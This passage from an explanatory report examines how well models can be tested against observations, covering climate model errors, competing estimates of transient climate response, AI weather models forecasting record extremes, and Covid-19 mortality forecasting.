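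The most prominent failure is in the tropical Pacific. In most models, greenhouse gases warm the eastern side more than the western side over recent decades, but observations show that the east has cooled relative to the west. Simpson and colleagues compared the observed trend for 1979–2023 with 495 model runs. Only one run had a trend as large as the best estimate of the observed trend, and only 20 had one as large as the low end of its uncertainty range. Natural variation in this region is large, but if the models represent it correctly, it is very unlikely to have produced the whole mismatch.

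Models also simulate warming and sea ice loss in the Southern Ocean since 1979, but it cooled slightly and its sea ice grew until a sudden contraction in recent years. This error may be connected to the one in the tropical Pacific, because cooling the Southern Ocean in a model also cools the tropical Pacific. Models have also missed much of the extra summer heat in western and central Europe and a strengthening of the winter jet stream over the North Atlantic, which affects European rainfall.

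Because of these regional errors, some of the models' agreement with observed global temperature may come from errors that cancel. Model runs in which the eastern Pacific warms more also tend to warm more globally. The real eastern Pacific has warmed little, yet the world has warmed more than that relationship would predict. A model that got the Pacific right might therefore have warmed too little globally. Arctic sea ice is a clearer example. In one study, the only runs that matched the observed ice loss warmed the whole planet too much.

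A mismatch can come from the observations rather than the model. Several studies had found that extreme winter cold was becoming more common in the Northern Hemisphere, contrary to the models, but the increase disappeared when researchers allowed for changes in where measurements were taken. But revising one satellite record of temperatures high above the tropics made its mismatch with the models worse. Simpson and colleagues also warn that mismatches are probably easier to publish than successes, and that anyone who checks enough regions and periods will find some mismatches by chance.

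Climate models have correctly predicted more than a general rise in temperature. They predicted that the Southern Hemisphere's westerly winds would shift towards the pole as the ozone layer thinned, and that the shift would pause as the layer began to recover. A trend line fitted to the earlier shift would have missed the pause.

### The record warmth of 2023 and 2024

The global temperature set a record in 2023 and another in 2024, when it was about 0.25 °C above the 2016 record. Gavin Schmidt and Zeke Hausfather, who had compared old projections with later observations alongside two colleagues, wrote in the *New York Times* that they could not explain what they were seeing. If the models had missed a real acceleration in warming, their record of success would have ended just as accurate projections began to matter most.

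Mann, Steinman and colleagues (2026), in *2024 global temperature record is consistent with model-predicted warming*, argue that the 2024 record was not unusual. They averaged 44 models to estimate the temperature change caused by humans, volcanoes and the sun, and scaled the result to fit observations from 1880 to 2022. They treated the remaining differences as natural variation, simulated 40,000 alternative histories with the same kind of variation, and counted how often 2024 was at least as warm as it really was. On average, this happened in about 12% of the simulations. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, had raised temperatures in 2024, as it had in 2016.

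Another team had called the jump in sea surface temperatures in 2023–24 a one-in-512-year event. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the 512-year figure describes the size of a jump in sea temperature, while the other describes how high the temperature of the whole surface was. A record temperature can be unsurprising even if the jump that led to it was unusually large.

The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Why 1.5°C warming arrived early* (2026) describes a study of when each climate model first has a year more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. Most put this between 2027 and 2031, three to seven years after it happened. Only the models with the fastest near-term warming got the date right. The researchers think El Niño was partly responsible for the early crossing, but that falling aerosol pollution from ships and East Asia may also have sped up the underlying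 warming. *Near-Term Inevitability, Long-Term Choice*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, is milder, saying that the models' crossing date "aligns with observations", particularly in the faster-warming ones.

Mann and colleagues reply that the cut in shipping pollution added at most about 0.09 watts per square metre, enough for less than 0.03 °C of warming by 2024. However, their own test is weak evidence of whether the original models had the right sensitivity, because they rescaled the models to fit the record up to 2022. The scaling factor was close to 1 (between 0.94 and 1.12), so the rescaling probably matters little for the average of the models, but it could hide large errors in individual ones.

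The two studies' findings are also closer than their titles suggest. If the world is warming by about 0.2 °C a decade, a temperature reached three to seven years early is 0.06 to 0.14 °C warmer than expected. If natural year-to-year variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, a one-in-eight year is about 0.12 °C warmer than expected. On these assumptions, both studies describe a year roughly a tenth of a degree warmer than the models' central estimate.

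A difference this small can't settle whether warming has sped up. If the underlying temperature were 0.1 °C higher than the models project, a year as warm as 2024 would have had a 43% chance instead of 12%, and 2024's exact temperature would have been about twice as probable. That is slight evidence for faster warming, but far too little to reject the models or to prefer the fast-warming ones because they matched one hot year. RealClimate's *2025 Updates* (2026) added another year of data to the site's comparisons of models and observations and found broadly similar results to the year before.

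### What more years of data could settle

Climate projections are most trustworthy for the rise in global average temperature over several decades under a known forcing. Even there, the typical error in the old projections was about 30%, and the record covers a rise of little more than 1 °C, so it does not test how clouds will behave in a world 3 °C warmer. Projections of total sea-level rise over a few decades, increasing global atmospheric humidity and strong Arctic warming have also matched observations well. These results do not support using the same models to predict rainfall in a particular valley.

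More years of observations will help answer some questions much sooner than others. Suppose the question is whether the world is warming by 0.2 or 0.3 °C a decade. With random variation of 0.1 °C from year to year, the difference would take about 17 years to reach twice its standard error. But warm years tend to follow warm years, and the correlation that Mann and colleagues found between neighbouring years raises the wait to about 24 years. Separate measurements of energy flows and aerosols may give an answer sooner.

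The next two decades of observations in the tropical Pacific should help test the models. If natural variation has been masking the response to greenhouse gases, that variation should eventually reverse, and the east should warm faster than the west. If the pattern of the past 45 years continues instead, the models' response is probably wrong. It will take a similar wait to tell whether the recent loss of Southern Ocean sea ice is the long-predicted decline or a temporary drop.

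Ice sheets are the hardest case because the processes that matter most have hardly begun. The IPCC's *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900* shows a possible contribution from rapid ice loss as a separate dashed curve, because the IPCC has low confidence in projections of those processes. A model could match thirty years of satellite data on melting and still be wrong about a collapse. By the time observations could show whether its projections of a collapse were right, much of the sea level rise might be unavoidable.

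## How should models that disagree be weighted? Estimates of climate sensitivity

The latest climate models give widely different estimates of how fast the world will warm. Their transient climate response (TCR), the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, ranges from 1.3 to 3 °C. Someone who needs a single projection can average the models, give some more weight than others, or look for an observation that shows where in the range the true value lies. Two studies from 2026 took the last approach and got quite different answers.

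### Why a share of the models is not a probability

If 6 of 30 models have a TCR above 2.4 °C, it doesn't follow that there is a 20% chance that the true value is above 2.4 °C. That inference might hold if the models were a random sample from a population centred on the truth, but they are the models that the world's modelling centres chose to build and submit. Their spread may be too narrow, because each centre submits its best attempt and none has the job of finding out how high or low a defensible model could go. It may also be too wide, because some of the models are poor.

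Many of the models are also related. Norwegian and Taiwanese modellers, for example, built theirs on an American model called CESM, and some centres submit several versions of one model. Suppose one centre submits three nearly identical versions with a TCR of 3.0 °C, and two others submit one model each, with 1.8 and 2.0 °C. The average is 2.6 °C if each model counts equally, but 2.3 °C if each centre does.

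Counting each family once corrects for copies, but not for errors that unrelated models share. Averaging doesn't reduce these shared errors, though it tends to cancel errors that differ between models. All the models use grid cells too large to show most clouds, and hardly any of their runs reproduced the recent trend in the tropical Pacific.

Researchers can explore the possibilities more deliberately by varying the parameters of a single model, as Hourdin's group did with the Paris model. In 2005, David Stainforth and colleagues published the results of more than 2,000 runs of a British model on volunteers' home computers. Versions that simulated the present climate about as well as other models of the time had sensitivities (the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide) ranging from below 2 °C to above 11 °C. The share of versions with a given sensitivity is not a probability either,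 because it depends on which parameters the researchers varied and by how much. All the versions have the same basic structure, so researchers can learn little from them about errors in that structure.

### Weighting by performance and independence

If models are neither equally good nor independent, it seems reasonable to give them unequal weights. A scheme that Reto Knutti and colleagues published in 2017 gives each model a weight proportional to

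exp(−D²/σ_D²) / (1 + sum over the other models of exp(−S²/σ_S²))

D measures how far the model's output is from a chosen set of observations, and S measures how far it is from another model's output. The numerator raises the weight of models that match the observations well, and the denominator lowers the weight of models that resemble others. If two models are identical and unlike all the rest, the denominator is 2 for each, so together they get the weight of one model.

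The analyst has to choose σ_D, which sets how quickly a model's weight falls as its distance from the observations grows. A model at distance 1 gets 37% of the weight of a perfect one if σ_D is 1, but only 2% if σ_D is 0.5. A very small σ_D gives nearly all the weight to one or two models that may have matched the observations by luck.

Researchers usually choose σ_D with the test mentioned earlier, which treats one model's output as the truth. They repeat the test with each model in turn and keep a value of σ_D for which the weighted projections come close to the futures those models simulated. The test is too easy if close relatives of the model treated as the truth stay in the ensemble, but the analyst can remove them. The test can't detect an error common to all the models, because the output treated as the truth contains it too.

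Performance weights can also favor a model because of a mistake. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, compared 30 models with satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it radiates to space. Most models underestimated how fast the imbalance has grown since 2001. The South Korean model KACE-1-0-G was one of the closest, but its imbalance hardly grew before 2014 or after 2015. Its good score probably came from a jump between those years, when the run switched from the historical record to an assumed future and seems to have left out volcanic dust.

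### The models that ran hot

Modelling centres run the same set of experiments for an international comparison, whose sixth round is called CMIP6. Its models have climate sensitivities from 1.9 to 5.6 °C, a wider range than in the previous round, and more of them are unusually high than unusually low. The main reason is that low clouds outside the tropics thin or shrink more with warming in these models. In a scenario close to current policies, several of the high-sensitivity models project more than 3 °C of warming by mid-century, according to Boardman and colleagues.

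The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) first estimated sensitivity separately from these models, using studies of physical processes, the warming since the nineteenth century and ancient climates. Its best estimate was 3 °C, with a 90% range of 2 to 5 °C, and its 90% range for TCR was 1.2 to 2.4 °C. It then combined these estimates with the models' projections and the observed warming, rather than simply averaging the models. The hot models remained useful for questions such as how rainfall will change once the world has warmed by 2 °C, because the answer depends much less on when that happens.

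Ancient climates provided a harder test of one hot model, version 2 of CESM, which has a sensitivity of over 5 °C. Jiang Zhu and colleagues used it to simulate the early Eocene, a very warm period about 50 million years ago. Tropical land in the simulation became hotter than 55 °C, too hot for the plants that fossils show lived there. When the team simulated the last ice age, the world was more than 11 °C colder than before industrialisation, while geological evidence suggests about 6 °C of cooling.

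These were good tests by the standards described earlier. The model's builders had not tuned it to either period, the temperature changes were much larger than those of the past century, and the result depended on the clouds that made the model so sensitive. Zhu's team later traced much of the problem to how the model handled ice in clouds. When they removed an unjustified limit on the number of ice crystals and shortened the time step, the sensitivity fell to about 4 °C, and the model still reproduced twentieth-century warming well.

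The tests are stronger evidence against this model than against high sensitivity in general. Other models may run hot for different reasons, and nobody knows ancient temperatures or carbon dioxide levels exactly. Boardman and colleagues even cite studies of the late Miocene, several million years ago, that favour a fairly high sensitivity of about 4 °C.

### An emergent constraint, step by step

An emergent constraint uses all the models, including the bad ones, to learn how something we can measure relates to something we want to predict. Here are five invented models.

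| Model | Warming since 1980, °C per decade | TCR, °C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| D | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| E | 0.35 | 2.6 |

The first step is to find a physical reason why the two columns should be related. Here the reason is the one behind the implied TCR that Hausfather's group calculated for old projections. If greenhouse gases caused most of the recent warming, a model that responds strongly to them should have warmed quickly already. The second step is to fit a line across the models:

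TCR = 0.45 + 6.2 × warming per decade

The third step is to insert the observed warming rate. If it is 0.21 °C per decade, the line gives a TCR of 1.75 °C, compared with 2.0 °C for the plain average of the five models.

The last step is to work out the uncertainty, which has two main sources. The observed warming includes natural variation, and if that shifted the rate by 0.02 °C per decade, the estimate would shift by 0.12 °C. The models also don't lie exactly on the line, so even a perfect observation would leave some uncertainty in the estimate.

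The calculation assumes that the real world falls on the same line as the models. If all five models respond too weakly for a given rate of past warming, the estimate will be too low, and neither source of uncertainty will reflect the error.

The line may also be due to chance. With 30 independent models, two unrelated quantities will have a correlation stronger than 0.36 about one time in twenty, so a researcher who tries 100 unrelated observables should expect about five false discoveries. With only ten independent families of models, that threshold rises to 0.63. *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization Based on Observations of Earth's Energy Imbalance* (Douville and Allan, 2026) reports that most statistical techniques for narrowing projections are sensitive to the choice of models, and that many no longer held when the sixth round of models replaced the fifth.

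Researchers can rarely compare such a constraint with the outcome. Bimpiri and colleagues did so for a short period. They fitted a line relating each run's energy imbalance in 2001–2012 to its warming between that period and 2013–2024. When they applied the line to the observed imbalance, it gave about the observed warming. But the runs were widely scattered. Of those whose imbalance matched the observations, one cooled and another warmed more than twice as fast as the real world. The researchers also knew the outcome before they began, so this was a hindcast.

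### The estimate from temperature

Boardman and colleagues applied the method to 31 CMIP6 models, with one run from each. Their observable was the warming between 1975–1985 and 2014–2024, averaged over four temperature datasets. They estimated a TCR of 1.81 °C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C.

The result changed little when the team varied the details of the analysis. Choosing other runs of the same models at random, 10,000 times, made little difference. Adding the years 2020 to 2024, including the two record years, raised the central estimate by less than 0.05 °C. Revisions to one of the temperature datasets had a larger effect and helped to raise the estimate about 0.1 °C above those of earlier studies. Most of the uncertainty comes from the models' scatter around the line. When the team multiplied their estimate of natural variability by 2.7, the largest factor implied by any model,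 the range widened only to 1.18–2.42 °C. They concluded that the records of 2023 and 2024 do not justify a higher estimate, and that keeping warming below 2 °C is still possible.

These checks don't address the main objection to using temperature. The cooling of the eastern Pacific, which most models failed to reproduce, increased low cloud cover for several decades, which reflected sunlight and slowed global warming. If the cooling was natural variation, the warming rate over those decades understates how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases. If the models are instead wrong about how the Pacific responds, the real world may not lie on their line. Boardman and colleagues mention this problem, but note that most studies of it concern the eventual warming rather than TCR.

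### What satellites add

Since 2001, a set of NASA instruments called CERES has continuously recorded the sunlight the Earth reflects and the heat it radiates. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Why is Earth's Energy Imbalance Growing?* reports on a workshop of 44 researchers, who concluded that the imbalance grew by 0.3 to 0.5 watts per square metre per decade between 2005 and 2024. It grew mainly because the planet became darker, with less ice near the poles and fewer clouds, and so absorbed more sunlight.

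Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found no clear relationship between a model's climate sensitivity and how fast its energy imbalance grows. A sensitive model warms quickly, so it loses more ice and cloud and absorbs more sunlight. But a warmer planet also radiates more heat, which offsets much of the gain. Suppose absorbed sunlight rises by 0.9 watts per square metre per decade in a sensitive model and outgoing heat by 0.5, while in an insensitive model sunlight rises by 0.4 and outgoing heat doesn't change. The imbalance grows by 0.4 in both. The models differ only in the two separate trends, and both trends are large in the satellite record.

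Myhre and colleagues found that every model with a sensitivity of 2.93 °C or less fell outside the range of the satellite measurements. Giving some of the models the observed sea temperatures brought them closer, but the low-sensitivity ones still fell well short, so the unusual temperature pattern in the Pacific probably doesn't explain the gap. Cleaner air could also have let in more sunlight, but a sensitivity of 2.5 °C would fit the record only if the models' trend in aerosol forcing were too small by at least half.

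This is good evidence against low sensitivity but much weaker evidence about which higher value is right, because the models above 4 °C differed widely in both trends.

Bimpiri and colleagues used the average size of the imbalance instead of its growth, and found that models with sensitivities of 3 to 5 °C matched it best. In a simple model with the settings they used, that corresponds to a TCR of roughly 1.8 to 2.3 °C. They also thought that natural variability or errors in the forcing explained the models' weak trends better than too low a sensitivity did.

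### The estimate from temperature and energy together

Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, combined the two kinds of evidence after trying to remove natural variability. In a climate model, natural variability is the difference between a single run and the average of all the model's runs. The team trained a statistical model to estimate this difference from a map of the year's temperatures, then applied it to maps of observed temperatures and subtracted the variability it estimated.

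The energy constraint used each model's trends in absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat. Plotted against each other, these trends put the models close to a line, so a single number, a model's position along the line, could describe each model. That number replaced past warming in the estimate of TCR.

Setting their separate results beside Boardman's shows where the disagreement comes from.

| Observable | Period | Best estimate of TCR, °C | 90% range, °C |
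|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (Boardman and colleagues) | 1975–2024 | 1.81 | 1.28–2.33 |
| Temperature, unfiltered (Gyuleva and colleagues) | 1981–2024 | 1.7 | 1.2–2.2 |
| Temperature, filtered (Gyuleva and colleagues) | 1981–2024 | 1.8 | upper end 2.3 |
| Temperature, filtered (Gyuleva and colleagues) | 2001–2024 | 2.0 | upper end 2.6 |
| Energy trends, unfiltered (Gyuleva and colleagues) | 2001–2024 | 2.4 | 1.8–3.0 |

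The two teams' estimates agree when both use temperature over nearly the same period. Removing natural variability adds only 0.1 °C to the estimate (0.2 °C for 1981–2014, the period used in an influential earlier study). Starting in 2001 adds another 0.2 °C, and switching from temperature to energy adds another 0.4 °C.

The increase from 1.8 to 2.0 °C may be due to chance. Gyuleva and colleagues used model output in place of observations and found that natural variability could shift the estimate by that much between the two periods. They also wrote in a conference abstract that constraints from shorter, more recent trends are much more uncertain.

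### How sure is 1.9 to 2.6?

Gyuleva and colleagues propose a TCR of 1.9 to 2.6 °C and call the range "very likely", the IPCC's term for 90% confidence. They took the overlap between their 90% ranges for temperature and energy, whereas Boardman's range comes from a single calculation. The lower end is the bottom of the energy range, and the upper end is the top of the temperature range for 2001–2024. They considered a more cautious upper end of 2.3 °C, from the longer temperature record, but thought that warming had probably shifted towards the faster-warming models.

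The overlap of two 90% ranges gets narrower the more they disagree, so it is not itself a 90% range. The unfiltered ranges, 1.2–2.2 and 1.8–3.0, overlap only between 1.8 and 2.2. Their disagreement should make us less confident, but the narrow overlap looks like a precise result.

A standard way to combine two estimates is to weight each by its precision. If the energy estimate and the temperature estimate for 2001–2024 had independent errors, this would give about 2.2 °C, with a 90% range of 1.9 to 2.6, so the proposed range is reasonable on that assumption. Using temperature since 1981 instead would give about 2.1 °C, with a range of 1.7 to 2.5. But both estimates come from the same models, so their errors aren't independent and the true uncertainty must be larger.

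The March 2026 preprint gives no overall best estimate. Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, reports that the published version gives 2.25 °C, which is the midpoint of the range and 25% above the IPCC's best estimate of 1.8 °C. Aris also reports that current policies would therefore lead to 3.25 °C of warming by 2100 instead of 2.6 °C. That figure comes from multiplying all the warming by 1.25, including the 1.4 °C or so that has already happened and that any acceptable model has to match. Increasing only the remaining 1.2 °C by a quarter gives a total of about 2.9 °C.

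The two 2026 ranges overlap between 1.9 and 2.33 °C, but they imply very different chances that TCR is below 1.9 °C. The chance is about 60% if Boardman's uncertainty follows a bell curve, and 5% if Gyuleva's range is read as a 90% range with equal tails.

No model matched both the temperature trend since 1981 and the energy trends since 2001, even after filtering. When the team used 2001–2024 for both, one family of models matched them. Douville and Allan found a similar conflict, with most models underestimating the growth of the imbalance but overestimating the warming. The temperature record alone lowered their projections of the future imbalance, while the satellite record alone raised them. When no model can match two observations at once, the likely explanation is a structural error common to the models, in which case neither line can be safely applied to the real world. I would put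 less weight on either range than its stated confidence suggests.

Outside scientists also had reservations. Aris quotes Drew Shindell of Duke University, who called the filtering valuable but was not yet convinced that radiation trends are a good way to judge models. Steven Sherwood of the University of New South Wales thought the conclusion plausible but said a better answer requires better models. Gyuleva said the result needs confirmation from other sources.

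Others have questioned the satellite trend. *Die Beschleunigung* (von Brackel, 2026) describes the climate scientist Bjorn Stevens telling the March workshop that something had to be wrong, because the trend would mean galloping climate change. Measurements from ocean temperature floats show a similar growth in the imbalance, but they can be used to check only the total. The new constraint depends on how that total divides into sunlight and heat, and CERES is the only satellite record of that division.

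### What would settle it

More years of temperature data should show whether the faster warming since 2001 was a lasting change. Gyuleva and colleagues think the satellite record is already long enough for the energy constraint, because models differ from one another much more than runs of the same model do. They attribute most of the remaining uncertainty to the models' scatter around the line. But their measure of natural variability comes from models that mostly underestimate the growth in the imbalance and may also underestimate its natural swings. Loeb (2026), in *Earth's Energy Imbalance*, reports that the imbalance has recently fallen appreciably because the Earth has been radiating more heat. A longer record would show whether this is a brief fluctuation, but Vrouwenvelder (2025) warns that several of the satellites needed to extend it are due for decommissioning.

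Better measurements of aerosols would help distinguish between the two main explanations for the darker planet. If the air became cleaner faster than the models assume, as Bimpiri and colleagues think, some of the extra absorbed sunlight is a forcing and not a sign of high sensitivity. The energy constraint would then overestimate the TCR.

Researchers could use the next round of models, CMIP7, for a test that needs no new observations. They could publish their observable, period, filter and method of combining estimates before the new results arrive, and then apply them unchanged. A relationship that held only by chance among the old models would probably disappear. The test will work only if modellers don't tune the new models to the satellite trends first. Gyuleva and colleagues point out that models agree on temperature and total imbalance partly because modellers tuned them to both,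 while nobody seems to have systematically tuned them to sunlight and heat separately. Modellers now have a reason to do so, because those trends appear to indicate a model's sensitivity.

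## Does frequent testing solve the problem? Weather, epidemics and economies

Climate modellers may wait decades for a fair test of a projection. Weather forecasters get one every day, epidemic forecasters got one every week during the Covid-19 pandemic, and economists get new figures every month or quarter. Weather forecasting has mostly overcome the problems of complicated models, but frequent testing has not been enough for epidemic and economic forecasting, largely because the systems they study keep changing, sometimes in response to the forecasts.

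| Forecast | How often new data test it | Does the system stay the same between tests? | Can the forecast change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, days ahead | Daily | Very nearly | No |
| Epidemic deaths, weeks ahead | Weekly | No, because the virus, the rules and people's habits change | Yes |
| Unemployment and inflation | Monthly or quarterly | Only until policy or expectations change | Yes |
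| Collapse of the world economy | Once, over decades | Nobody knows | Perhaps |

### Trusting a model without understanding its parameters

A model that forecasts the temperature twice a day gives 730 comparisons between forecast and measurement a year at every location. They aren't all independent, because when Paris is hot, Brussels often is too, and the next day may also be hot. But the weather in most places changes completely within a couple of weeks, so even one city provides a few dozen separate tests a year. The 17 old climate projections, by contrast, all covered parts of a single rise in temperature.

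For half a century, forecasters relied on models that solve the equations of motion for the atmosphere. Their forecasts gained about a day of useful range per decade, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026). Since 2022, neural networks have overtaken these models on most standard scores. Each network has millions of parameters, none of which represents a physical quantity such as the speed of falling ice. A computer adjusts the parameters until the network can predict the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead from its current state. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

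One of these networks, GraphCast, beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Another, GenCast, which produces an ensemble of forecasts, beat the leading physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320. Nobody can say what most of the parameters do, but everyday forecasting doesn't require this, because its purpose is to predict the next few days' weather and forecasters can check directly whether the model does so, like the wind farm operator in the earlier example.

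### Storms missing from the training data

The usual score is an average over the whole globe and mostly over ordinary days. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines what this average can hide by comparing versions of a network called FourCastNet trained with and without strong storms. The researchers trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For another, they deleted every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which roughly means every moment with a tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version without a random quarter of the data but with all the strong storms. They then tested the versions on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category, in which the pressure fell below 970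 hectopascals.

The full version and the control forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms failed, with pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa, not far below the lowest tropical values in its training data. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in those data, the model predicted that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in a day in 2023, but every forecast from this version showed the hurricane weakening at first. Anyone who relied on this version would have prepared for a Category 3 storm, with no sign that the forecast was wrong.

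Yet all three versions scored about the same on global weather, weaker storms and even the paths of the strongest storms. This is partly because cyclones cover so little of the globe. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 0.5% of the grid points in climate simulations. If errors were the same size everywhere and then doubled inside cyclones, the global average error would rise by only about 0.5%.

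Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data that left out strong storms in only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions could still forecast some Category 5 storms there, apparently because the data included similar storms from elsewhere. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics didn't help, because different processes drive them. Messori and colleagues report that two AI models forecast Dubai's extreme rainfall of 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in the models' training data. Transfer from other regions may explain this success too.

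### Record heat, cold and wind

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether AI models have this weakness when real weather breaks records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared several AI models with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They identified every case in 2020 in which a patch of land broke its 1979–2017 record for the month, which gave about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES over all days, but HRES was more accurate on the records at nearly every forecast range. The AI models' errors also grew steadily with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

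In October 2026, two other teams argued that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in it each give a single forecast, and training them to minimise squared error makes that forecast an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 37, 39 or 41 °C, and the record is 40. The average is 39, so the model doesn't predict a record, although there is a one-in-three chance of one. If the high turns out to be 41, the forecast is 2 degrees too low, even though the odds behind it were right.

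Comparing ensembles avoids this problem, because an ensemble can give some probability to 41. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022, and the AI ensembles performed better. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles and found that they performed better on heat and cold records at almost every range from two to ten days. Their advantage grew as heat records became more extreme but shrank as wind records did.

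This is good evidence that AI models can forecast records. But averaging doesn't fully explain why HRES did better in the earlier study. In the example, a single run equally likely to come out at 37, 39 or 41 would predict the right number of records in the long run. On days when a record fell, though, it would be 2 degrees too low on average, just like the averaged forecast, and its typical error would be larger.

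One possible explanation is the choice of data treated as the truth. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own analysis of the weather. HRES also scored best when they used the same data for every model, but those data were HRES's own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues returned to the single forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking.

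Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 journal articles on extreme weather and still conclude that physics-based models forecast records better, but almost all of their evidence on records comes from single, averaged forecasts. The results for ensembles don't contradict Sun's experiment either. A heat record is usually new only for one place and month, and the training data probably contain similar heat elsewhere. Sun's team, however, had removed strong tropical storms anywhere in the world from the training data.

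Even the newer AI models still have some weaknesses. In Chalumeau's tests on storms from 2025, the best AI ensemble located the storm more accurately than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms compared, but it underestimated the strongest winds. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that an older AI model, Pangu-Weather, predicted typhoon paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns.

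### CovidSim and its 940 parameters

CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London, helped turn the British government towards suppressing Covid-19 in March 2020. It simulates people in homes, schools, universities and workplaces, and estimates how many would die under different restrictions. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, counted 940 parameters. Many, such as those for vaccination, had no role in the Covid runs. With advice from the model's developers, Edeling's team varied 60 parameters over the course of the work. The final study varied 19, and the team ran the model about 3,000 times for it in each of two scenarios.

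Three of the 19 parameters accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other. These were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how far social distancing reduces contacts, and how long people with suspected infections take to isolate. The model therefore had many sloppy directions, but knowing this was little help in March 2020, because two of the three important parameters depended on how people would respond to rules they had never lived under.

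Relative to their averages, the inputs were uncertain by about 20%, and the predicted deaths by 61% in one scenario and 39% in the other. The uncertainty roughly tripled in the first scenario and doubled in the second. Growth of this size isn't unusual for a model with many inputs. A model that simply multiplied 19 independent numbers, each 20% uncertain, would have an output about 100% uncertain.

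More seriously, even this wide spread of results didn't match the real death toll well. In the scenario with stricter control, Imperial's original report had predicted 8,700 deaths. Edeling's runs averaged almost twice that number, and a few gave five or six times as many, but the runs as a whole clearly underpredicted the real number of deaths. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, which suggests that the real one had started earlier than the modellers assumed. As at Yucca Mountain, sampling many parameter values could not make up for a wrong assumption that all the runs shared.

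Edeling and colleagues point out that Imperial's team had not claimed that these runs would match the deaths of the following months. Its main message was that the country would need several measures at once, and its report also showed that doing nothing would be disastrous. Nobody could check that last claim against the British death toll, because the government intervened.

### The US Forecast Hub

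Forecasts for the next few weeks are much easier to test. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a university laboratory in Massachusetts set up the Covid-19 Forecast Hub to collect them. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly deaths made one to four weeks ahead over 79 weeks. They compared each model with a baseline whose central forecast was that deaths would stay at the previous week's level. The score penalised forecasts for missing the outcome and for giving needlessly wide ranges. Of the 26 models other than the baseline and the Hub's own ensemble, 17 beat the baseline.

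| Model | Error relative to the baseline | Outcomes inside its 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes (best single model) | 0.63 | 93% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% |

The ensemble, which combined all the eligible forecasts each week, was only slightly better than the best single model. Its main advantage was consistency. It rarely gave the best forecast for a particular state and week, but it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. The leading single models also changed between phases of the pandemic, so a health official could not have known in advance which one to follow.

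Most models predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, which is when good forecasts would have been most useful. The ensemble did the same, because most of the models in it shared the error. Forecasts also got worse quickly as they extended further ahead. Errors were about 76% larger at four weeks than at one week, and for the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, errors at 20 weeks were about three to four times as large as at one week.

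Cramer's team scored 556,050 separate predictions, but these covered only a few waves of infection. Between waves the virus changed, people got vaccinated and governments rewrote their rules, so a model that had done well in one wave had hardly been tested under the conditions it would face in the next.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast doesn't change a storm's path, but people who read that an epidemic is about to get worse may stay at home. Cramer and colleagues call this a feedback loop, and it makes a forecast's accuracy hard to interpret.

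Suppose that 10,000 people will die if nobody takes precautions, and that people's precautions prevent 500 deaths for every 1,000 in the official forecast. If the forecast is 10,000, only 5,000 people die, so the forecast is twice the actual toll. If the forecast is 6,667, precautions prevent 3,333 deaths and 6,667 people die, as forecast. An accurate forecast is therefore possible, but the forecaster has to know how people will react to it. In this example, publishing the accurate forecast is worse than publishing the forecast of 10,000, because 1,667 more people die.

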